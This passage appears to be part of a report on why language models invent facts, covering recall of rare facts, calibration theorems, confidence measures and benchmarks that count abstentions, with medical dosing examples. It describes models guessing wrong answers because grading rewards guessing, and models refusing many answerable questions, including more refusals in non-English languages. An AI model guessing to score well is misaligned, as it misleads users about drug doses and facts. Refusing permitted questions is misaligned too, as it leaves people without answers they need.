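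Size still predicts how many obscure facts a model can produce. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and had models answer them from memory. Across 93 models with published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Reasoning, by contrast, has improved in smaller models. By one estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 reasons as well as a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. A small, recent medical model could therefore do well on exam questions that reward reasoning but lack rare facts that a larger model has.

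### Facts that models store but don't recall

Earlier researchers mostly read such results as a limit on what models can learn. By Li's account, Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size, and Mallen and colleagues found that models answering from memory are unreliable on less popular subjects, where retrieval still succeeds. But a wrong answer about a rare fact doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Wang and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2021 with BART. After training on 20 passages, BART restored 87.3% of the answers deleted from them. After training on 6,020 passages, it restored only 3.9%, so it clearly no longer stored most of them. Yet even when the researchers trained BART on few enough passages for it to retain most of the facts, it failed most questions about them.

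Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, without search. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. To test storage, they gave the model the original article text up to the word before the answer, then either let it continue or asked the question. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time in either version. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the order of the text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). They counted a fact as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

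The leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts, meaning those whose Wikipedia pages get few visits, made up much of the shortfall, as the figures for Gemini 3 Pro show.

| Gemini 3 Pro, no search | Most-visited fifth of pages | Least-visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
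| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference, in 104 comparisons, between questions that copied the article's phrasing and natural rephrasings. But GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when it reversed the order. Other researchers named this weakness the reversal curse and took it to mean that a model trained on "A is B" never learns "B is A". Calderon and colleagues doubt that, because the same models did about as well or better on reverse questions than on direct ones when they could choose from a list of options. The models seem to store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer when the question reverses the order.

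The test favours their conclusion because it counts a fact as stored after one success out of two, but as recalled only after four out of four. A model that misses a single reverse question therefore has a "recall failure". The comparison between popular and rare facts is more reliable, because the same rules applied to both groups. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which covers fairly prominent subjects, while Li's questions cover much more obscure ones. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

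Whether storage or recall is the main limit depends on the model and the fact. In Google's small open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models had failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, so storage is still a serious limit for small models. For the largest models, recall is mostly the limit on facts of Wikipedia's prominence. For very obscure facts, it could be either storage or recall, because Li's test measured only whether the answers were right and so can't separate the two.

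### What longer reasoning recovers

In Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning before answering helped models designed for reasoning recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This is good evidence that reasoning mainly helps a model reach what is already in its parameters. Reasoning also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

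In an example from Gekhman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also got him right without reasoning when the researchers gave it that list with the answer removed. Repeating "Let me think" in place of reasoning also helped, but on one set of questions the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

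A model risks recalling a false fact while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact in the reasoning with a separate, search-enabled call to the same model. On one set of questions, reasoning with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for reasoning with at least one false fact. On a second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

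### Errors copied from the training text

A model can also store a fact perfectly and still be wrong, because the text it learned from was wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and point to studies in which models repeated common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and, in medicine, false text that someone had planted. They offer no formal analysis of it, since the mechanism is obvious: next-word training rewards the model for predicting a popular myth about vaccines just as it does for predicting a correct dose. Later training reduces some of these errors, particularly the well-known ones. A mistake that appears on a few obscure pages is less likely to attract anyone's attention. (Statements that were right when someone wrote them and have since changed are a separate problem.)

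### Why good prediction leads to guessing

Training a model only on true statements would not stop it from inventing facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that such a model will still produce false statements at a certain rate if it predicts text well and the facts follow no rule.

Their proof uses an old statistical idea called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species new to her is about 20%. The same estimate works for facts. If 20% of the statements in a training text state a fact that appears nowhere else in it, about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern facts that the training text never mentioned.

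A model that predicts the source well has to give such unseen statements about 20% of its probability. It cannot tell which are true, and far more of them are false. For a person's birthday, for example, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements, and a model that writes text according to its probabilities will write them.

The property that forces this is a kind of calibration. It concerns the probabilities that the model assigns to whole statements, rather than any confidence it expresses in words. Among the statements to which the model gives a certain probability, the average frequency in the source must equal that probability. Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds with 99% probability, is:

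hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible false statements) − 7/√n

M is the share of facts seen exactly once among n training documents. The conditions are strict in that each document must contain at most one fact, and all the documents must be true and drawn independently from a source that doesn't change. The facts must also be arbitrary, so that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true.

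This version has no questions in it, because the model simply produces text. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang added questions and the option of answering "I don't know" in 2025. In their setting, each question c has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list independently of all other questions, and each answer has only one wording. The training text contains no errors, and the test questions come up as often as they do in that text. For any method of training on N examples, with at least 99% probability:

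err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of plausible wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number for any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the source give to the answers that the model rates above 1/min|E_c|. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, so pre-training tends to make δ small. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above sr when N is large, so the bound can't be much higher.

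### An example with 1,000 doses

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of drug doses, 200 of which are the only mention of their drug's dose. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, which roughly implies that a calibrated model will get at least about one dosing question in five wrong.

The errors come from drugs whose doses the training text never gave. The model may have memorised the doses of all 200 drugs, which serve only to estimate how often drugs with missing doses will come up.

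With only 1,000 statements, the full formula gives a negative bound, which is uninformative, because the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 2.4, far larger than the singleton rate of 0.2. The bound becomes useful only with much more text. Every row of the table uses a singleton rate of 20%, 499 plausible wrong doses per question, and δ = 0.

| Dosing statements (N) | Seen once | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Proven minimum error rate |
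|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.418 | None |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.329 | None |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.118 | 7.8% |
| 100,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 0.015 | 18.1% |

The assumption of 499 wrong doses is generous, since many drugs come in only a few strengths. With ten plausible wrong doses, the term 2/min|E_c| is 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate. A model would still guess wrong most of the time, but this theorem wouldn't prove it.

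The singleton rate is calculated over mentions rather than drugs. If the text covers 1,000 drugs and mentions 200 of them once and the other 800 ten times each, then N is 8,200 and the singleton rate is only 2.4%, even though 20% of the drugs appear only once. The error rate is an average over questions, and people ask about common drugs more than rare ones, so it can be low even when most answers about rare drugs are wrong.

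### Why error isn't inevitable

The theorem applies to base models, which have been through pre-training only. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never state a falsehood if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict text poorly, and so be badly calibrated in their sense. A base model rarely abstains because it imitates published text, and people rarely publish that they don't know something, such as the dose of a drug.

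Chatbots go through further training after pre-training, which can teach them to abstain. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after the further training. δ is therefore probably not small in a finished chatbot, which would make the bound on the chatbot's errors weak. Chatbots still guess partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

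Two later studies examine whether giving up calibration is enough to reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately miscalibrated a model by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that miscalibration doesn't help by itself. In Kalai and Vempala's original setting, hallucination depends on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data, which *Innovation* uses its title to name. A model with no innovation can't hallucinate, and one with some almost certainly will, whether or not it is calibrated and however much data it has. The results are compatible because Miao and Kearns moved probability towards statements the model had already seen.

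The more serious objection is to the assumption that facts are arbitrary. In the original framework, a statement is false if the source would never produce it, and nothing the model has read makes one unseen statement more likely than another. But a model can work out many medical statements from what it has read. If a drug's dose is 10 mg per kilogram, it can work out that a child who weighs 18 kg needs 180 mg, even though that exact statement may appear in no document. Kalai and Vempala accept this and exclude such systematic facts, which they see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate. The theorem is best read as a warning about facts that one has to look up. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the theorem also has a practical use, since simple counts from the training data can indicate how often a well-calibrated model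 will hallucinate.

### Common and rare facts in medicine

None of these experiments on storage and recall used specifically medical facts, so they can only suggest what to expect in medicine. Models should easily recall the age at which the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends starting mammograms, because news reports, hospital websites and patient leaflets all repeat it. Much less has been written about the thousands of rare diseases, so a small model has probably not stored many details about them. A leading model may well have stored those details but be unable to produce them without reasoning first.

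The direction of a question also matters in diagnosis. An article about a rare disease usually names the disease and then lists its signs, but a doctor starts from the signs and needs the name. This reverse question is harder than those in Calderon and colleagues' test, which each had a single answer. If the pattern holds, a chatbot that describes a rare disease accurately when given its name could still fail to suggest it for a patient who has it. A doctor who checks the chatbot by asking about the disease by name would then overestimate how well it can diagnose the disease.

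Accuracy fell sharply when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from medical exam questions, as we would expect if models recognise many answers that they can't recall. Invented references are harder to explain. Kalai and Vempala argue that references shouldn't suffer from the effect they describe, because authors, universities and indexes list even uncited articles several times. Yet the chatbots that Seifi and Seyfi tested invented many of their neurocritical care references. If Kalai and Vempala are right about how often references recur, these inventions must have another cause, perhaps limited storage, poor recall or the instruction to supply exactly ten references.

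When a question uses a brand name, the model has to identify the drug's active ingredient before it can recall the dose. Most of the literature on paracetamol calls it paracetamol or acetaminophen, while a parent asking about a child's dose may call it Panadol or Tylenol. Those brands are famous enough to cause little trouble, but for a brand sold only in one small country, the link to the ingredient may appear in very few documents. Reasoning should help, since the model can write down the ingredient before it answers. If it writes down the wrong one, though, it may give the correct dose of a drug the child isn't taking.

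Calculating a child's dose requires both a systematic fact and an arbitrary one. Multiplying by weight is systematic, so a model can do it for a child it has never read about. The amount per kilogram is arbitrary, and for a drug that doctors seldom give to children, it may appear in only a few places in the training text, while the adult dose appears in many. A wrong figure is harder to spot within a fluent calculation than on its own, so a parent or nurse should check the amount per kilogram first.

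Local guidelines are the hardest case. A regional screening programme may publish its rules once, in a language with little online text, and a closed-book model asked about them could easily answer with the American rule, which appeared far more often in its training text. A hospital's internal antibiotic policy may never have been online. Neither a larger model nor more reasoning can recover a document that was never in the training text, so the model can only guess, abstain or request the policy.

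## How a model can know when not to answer

A model that has never read a hospital's antibiotic policy should say so when a nurse asks about it. To do this reliably, it needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and its training must reward "I don't know" over a guess when that likelihood is low. Most tests of language models instead favor guessing, even when the answer is unlikely to be right.

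### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of naming the right dose scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance is 2%. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. This also applies to a model that can search, when the search finds nothing conclusive.

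Kalai and colleagues also looked at how ten widely used tests score "I don't know". Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. If two models have identical knowledge, but one abstains whenever it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher on all nine right-or-wrong tests because some of its guesses are correct. Adding a few special tests for hallucination won't change this much, because a developer who does well on those still loses points on the others. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the scoring of the main tests changed.

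This argument about incentives doesn't show how closely developers follow test scores. Some developers evidently accept lower scores. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) asked thirteen models the same short factual questions without letting them search. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer 1.1% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5%.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a line to each test question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number such as 0.9. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

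E = p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Putting both terms over 1 − t gives:

E = [p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t] / (1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, E is above zero, and answering therefore beats abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t.

At a threshold of t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain even though its answer would probably be right. The table shows the result for the same 80% chance at other thresholds.

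| t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which looks like a mistake, as their formula gives 3.) Such penalties are an old idea in human exams, and Kalai and colleagues list India's medical entrance exam, NEET, among those that have used them.

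The right value of t depends on the harm an error would do. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one does harm L, the expected value of answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so t should be L/(1 + L). For a question about which company makes a drug, a wrong answer may do only as much harm as a right one does good, so L is 1 and t is 0.5. If a wrong dose for a child is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, t is 0.99.

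This assumes that abstaining does no harm, but a nurse in a remote clinic may have nobody else to ask. If the harm of abstaining is A, answering is the better choice when p is greater than (L − A)/(1 + L). With L = 9, raising A from 0 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7.

Kalai and colleagues don't expect test designers to agree on such harms, which vary with the question, the application and the user. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold t, provided that the instructions state it. One model can then be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. If the penalty is hidden, a harsher one favours models that abstain more often. Stated thresholds also allow a simple check, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. As t rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model should answer fewer questions, and at t = 0.9 at least 90% of its answers should be right.

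### Calibration and its limits

The rule assumes that the model can roughly estimate p. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually check this by grouping answers into confidence bands, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The average gap is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

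To decide which answers to withhold, a model needs to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 74% of the time could attach 74% confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to withhold. The usual measure of how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones is the ROC-AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 50%, and a perfect method scores 100%.

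### Word probabilities

The confidence measures that need the least extra computation use the probabilities that the model already calculates as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the words gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalises long answers. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, even though each word was highly probable. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the inverse of the geometric mean of the word probabilities, which here is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over alternative words at each step, averaged over the answer.

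All three mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. A model may split its probability between "begin screening" and "start screening" while giving a high probability to one age, and the low probability for "begin" then lowers the score of a correct answer. Claim-conditioned probability is designed to remove this effect by ignoring alternatives that would leave the meaning unchanged. Written reasoning causes a different problem, because a "40" in the reasoning makes "40" probable in the final answer even if the reasoning was weak.

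### Stated confidence

A user can also ask any chatbot how sure it is, without technical access to the model. But the model writes "90%" the same way it writes a dose, and people who write about medicine often sound sure of themselves. Researchers have to test each model to find out whether the number carries any information.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since he was born in the autumn. The differences between the answers show that the model was guessing, which a single answer would not have revealed.

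Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, turns this into a measurement. The procedure is to ask the same question several times, say ten, with the usual randomness in word choice, and then group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model can judge, so "at 40" and "from the age of forty" count as one answer. The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

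H = −Σ s × log₂ s

Here s is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give H = 0. A split of five, three and two gives 1.49 bits, and ten answers with different meanings give 3.32 bits. Unlike word probabilities, this measure doesn't depend on phrasing, but it requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing their meanings.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose an error that it makes every time. Suppose that most of a model's training text on mammography predates the US Preventive Services Task Force's decision to lower the recommended starting age for screening from 50 to 40. The model may then answer "50" ten times out of ten, so the entropy of its answers is zero. A medical myth that was common in the training text would have the same effect. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times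 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three each time. The correct answer is one, so picking the more frequent answer would not have helped. Asking another company's model is a better check, but only to the extent that the two models were trained on different text.

Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. A model asked when mammograms should start might say 40, 45 or 50 on different attempts because medical bodies disagree. Naming the organisation in the question would remove this variation.

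### Signals inside the model

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. A researcher can collect statements known to be true or false, record the activations each one produces, and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the true statements from the false ones. The probe then rates new statements.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, compared 18 methods on nine collections of general factual claims, using three small models with at most about 8 billion parameters each. The task was to rate single claims regardless of who wrote them, so the researchers left out methods based on repeated answers, which need the original question. Their own probe, INTRA, combines several of the middle layers. Only the system in the last row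 could search.

| Method | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 61.4% |
| Perplexity | 67.5% |
| Probe on a single layer (SAPLMA) | 68.0% |
| Probability of the whole statement | 68.8% |
| Stated score | 72.0% |
| Probe on several layers (INTRA) | 73.3% |
| Stated score, with five search results | 77.5% |

All of these are far from dependable. The best probe scored little more than a point higher than simply asking the model. Model size mattered more than method, since the much larger GPT-4.1 scored 84.0% without search.

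The averages also hide some weaknesses. Word probabilities worked better for popular subjects and failed on the rarest, where it is most important to detect that a model can't answer reliably. Probes often failed on material unlike their training examples. One did well on the collection its inventors used when they introduced it, but badly on claims taken from longer texts. None of the nine collections was specifically medical, so a hospital would have to test a probe on clinical questions before relying on it. The hospital would also need access to the model's internal workings, which a patient using a chatbot doesn't have.

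Probes don't clearly solve the problem of consistent errors either. If a model learned a myth the same way it learned facts, the myth may produce much the same activations as a fact. All the measures described here rely on information from the model itself, and finding a consistent error requires outside evidence.

### Tests that record abstentions

Three public tests of closed-book recall count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers. Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified from an earlier OpenAI test of 4,326 questions. The earlier test contained errors and repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept 1,000 hard questions, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. Models score almost perfectly when they can search, so the test is useful only for measuring what they remember.

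Its headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts *a* of *N* questions and gets *c* right, F1 is 2*c*/(*N* + *a*). One more attempt raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, and lowers it if the chance is smaller. The leader in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 55.6%, so it would gain on average from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right, even if the guess was more likely to be wrong.

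*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a closed-book part called FACTS Parametric. Its 2,104 questions reflect what many people want to know, and their answers appear in Wikipedia. To make it hard, the researchers dropped every question that any of five open models could answer. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of questions correctly and declined only 1.4%.

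The main measure there is accuracy, which put OpenAI's o3 ahead of its successor, GPT-5, by 57.0% to 55.7%. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions and got about 41% wrong, while GPT-5 declined 13.3% and got about 31% wrong. If the scoring deducted one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5 would lead by about 25 to 16. The model that declined more often ranked lower on accuracy, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

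AA-Omniscience does deduct a point for a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote it for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An automated system drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including health and law. The models had no documents or tools, and their instructions said that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which corresponds to t = 0.5. A separate "hallucination rate" divides the wrong answers by all those that weren't fully right:

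hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in 2025. A program that declined every question would have come fourth.

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting faulty ones, which lowered scores by about 2 points on average. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 private questions, which models still answer without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with a score of 48. In a later edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46.

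Claude Fable 5.1 nevertheless has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since its score is 46, it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly (68 − 46). It didn't give a fully right answer to 32% of the questions, and it gave a wrong answer instead of declining in about 69% of those cases (22/32). The same calculation works for other models, including GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' earlier 2026 ranking, at 57%, and a score of 20.

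| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025, original test) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026, original test) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026, revised test) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026, revised test) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

GPT-5.5 answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5, but when it didn't answer correctly, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon was right less often than Claude Fable 5.1, but also wrong far less often. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. With the 9-point penalty for t = 0.9, it would score −130 per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 18. Neither model was told of such a penalty, and either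 might have declined more questions if it had been.

The hallucination rate is misleading on its own. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's ranking listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as best, with a rate of 1%. A model can achieve that by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however little it knows. The rate can also rise as a model improves. If a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 25% (10 of 40). If it then learns the answers to 20 of the 30 it declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 50% (10 of 20).

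Overall rankings don't necessarily hold for health questions. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score overall, but Grok 4 did best in health. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a model by its results in the relevant field. The questions are all in English and draw mostly on sources from English-speaking countries, so a high health score is little evidence of how well a model would answer questions about a local guideline in Portuguese.

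Some general rankings have begun to give modest credit for restraint. In Artificial Analysis' main index of model ability, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%. A smaller index for models that make decisions, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in November, goes further. Every right answer scores above 50 and every wrong one below 50, and the model's confidence moves the score within each half, so a wrong answer given with low confidence scores higher than one given with high confidence. The index also varies the wording of the "I don't know" option and checks whether a model's probabilities stay the same when the options change order, because a probability that depends on the order is not a reliable measure of confidence in the answer.

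### Confidence on medical questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, May 2025) tested the confidence that twelve models stated when answering medical exam questions. Those models are now well out of date. The researchers took 655 multiple-choice questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, for a total of 1,965. Two doctors checked a fifth of them and found the clinical meaning unchanged. Each model answered from the question and options alone, dividing 100% of its confidence among the four options.

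On average, the twelve models were 76.1% confident when right and 74.4% confident when wrong. Weaker models tended to be more confident (r = −0.40). Four models, including one specialised for medicine, were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The table shows four of the twelve models.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
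| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Qwen2-7B was overconfident. Qwen2-72B's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but its confidence differed by only about 2 points between right and wrong answers, while individual values typically varied by nearly 20. A doctor who saw "58% confident" would have learned roughly how accurate the model was overall, but almost nothing about whether that particular answer was right. GPT-4o had a larger gap between right and wrong answers, at 5.4 points, but this is still too small to act on.

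In practice, unlike in exam questions, the right answer often depends on something the user hasn't said. A parent might ask for "the dose for my daughter" without giving her weight. Even if the model is quite certain of the amount per kilogram, it should ask what she weighs before naming a dose. Repeating the question might reveal that information is missing if the model assumed a different weight each time, but not if it always assumed 20 kg.

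A test of this ability can take a complete case, remove one detail that decides the answer, such as a weight, an allergy or a pregnancy, and check whether the model identifies what is missing. Including the complete version too would catch a model that asks for more information every time. The general tests above do little to encourage requests for missing details. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified both count a request for more context as a question not attempted, the same as "I don't know". A model that asks for the child's weight therefore gets the same credit as one that answers "I don't know", although the request helps the parent much more.

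### Teaching a model to abstain, and what it costs

Developers can teach a model to abstain by example. They ask it many questions with known answers, several times each, and note which ones it usually gets wrong. They then train it further with "I don't know" as the target response to those questions. The examples have to match the particular model, since models differ in which questions they get wrong. Training the model on the missing facts instead can increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucination at first but later increased it.

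Another approach is to let the model answer freely and reward the result. The reward can follow the scoring rule above, with its penalty of t/(1 − t), or it can depend on the confidence the model states. If the model states confidence q, the deduction is (q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the model's actual chance of being right, the expected deduction is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. For example, a model with an 80% chance of being right loses 0.16 on average if it states 80%, but 0.20 if it states 100%.

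Any confidence threshold also withholds some right answers. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might have a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 dosing questions, an 80% chance on each of 30 others, and a 30% chance on each of the last 30.

| Threshold t | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 9 |
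| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 33 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 prevents 21 errors and loses 9 right answers, which is worthwhile. Raising it further to 0.9 prevents 6 more errors but loses 24 more right answers. That is worthwhile if a wrong dose does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, which is true of many drugs.

These figures depend on the model generally being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If it declined 60 questions at random, it would give about 28 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Users would lose 43 right answers, and the error rate among the remaining answers would still be 29%. Most of the models that Omar and colleagues tested were closer to this case than to the one in the table.

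A model that often declines to answer can still be unreliable when it does answer. Claude Opus 4 declined nearly two thirds of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and was right on only 54.1% of the rest. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of FACTS Parametric and was right on 49.6% of the questions it attempted. On AA-Omniscience, counting only answers that were either right or wrong, about 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's were right, compared with 76% of Claude Fable 5.1's. The three tests use different questions, so the results don't measure progress precisely, but they suggest that models are now much better at choosing when not to answer. These figures don't show how many right answers Gemini 4 Carbon withheld. Asking it the same questions again, with an instruction always to answer, would give an estimate.

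Refusals may also affect some patients more than others. When Vazhentsev and colleagues asked their small models to rate claims in languages other than English, the models refused or did something similar in up to 58% of cases. A patient who doesn't write in English could get many more refusals than one who does, even when the model has the relevant fact.

Kalai and colleagues point out that, besides answering or declining, a model can leave out a detail it is unsure of or say which part of its answer is doubtful. Asked about a child's dose of a rarely used drug, it could explain that the dose depends on weight, say that it isn't sure of the amount per kilogram, and tell the parent to get that figure from a pharmacist or the package leaflet. The parent then has only one number to look up and doesn't risk dosing the child from the model's wrong guess.

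## How accurate medical answers from memory are

The best current models get about 95% of US medical licensing questions right without looking anything up, but 70% to 77% when the answer options are removed. If a question mentions an invented disease, many models describe it as though it existed.

### Licensing exam scores

Most published scores come from MedQA-USMLE, a set of four-option questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step in treatment. MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, tests one fact per question. Both are closed-book tests. In 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal reported new results alongside earlier ones.

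| Model (year of result) | MedQA-USMLE | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (2022) | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| Codex (2022) | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.1% | 73.7% |
| Med-PaLM 2 (2023) | 86.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (2026) | 91.9% | 74.1% |
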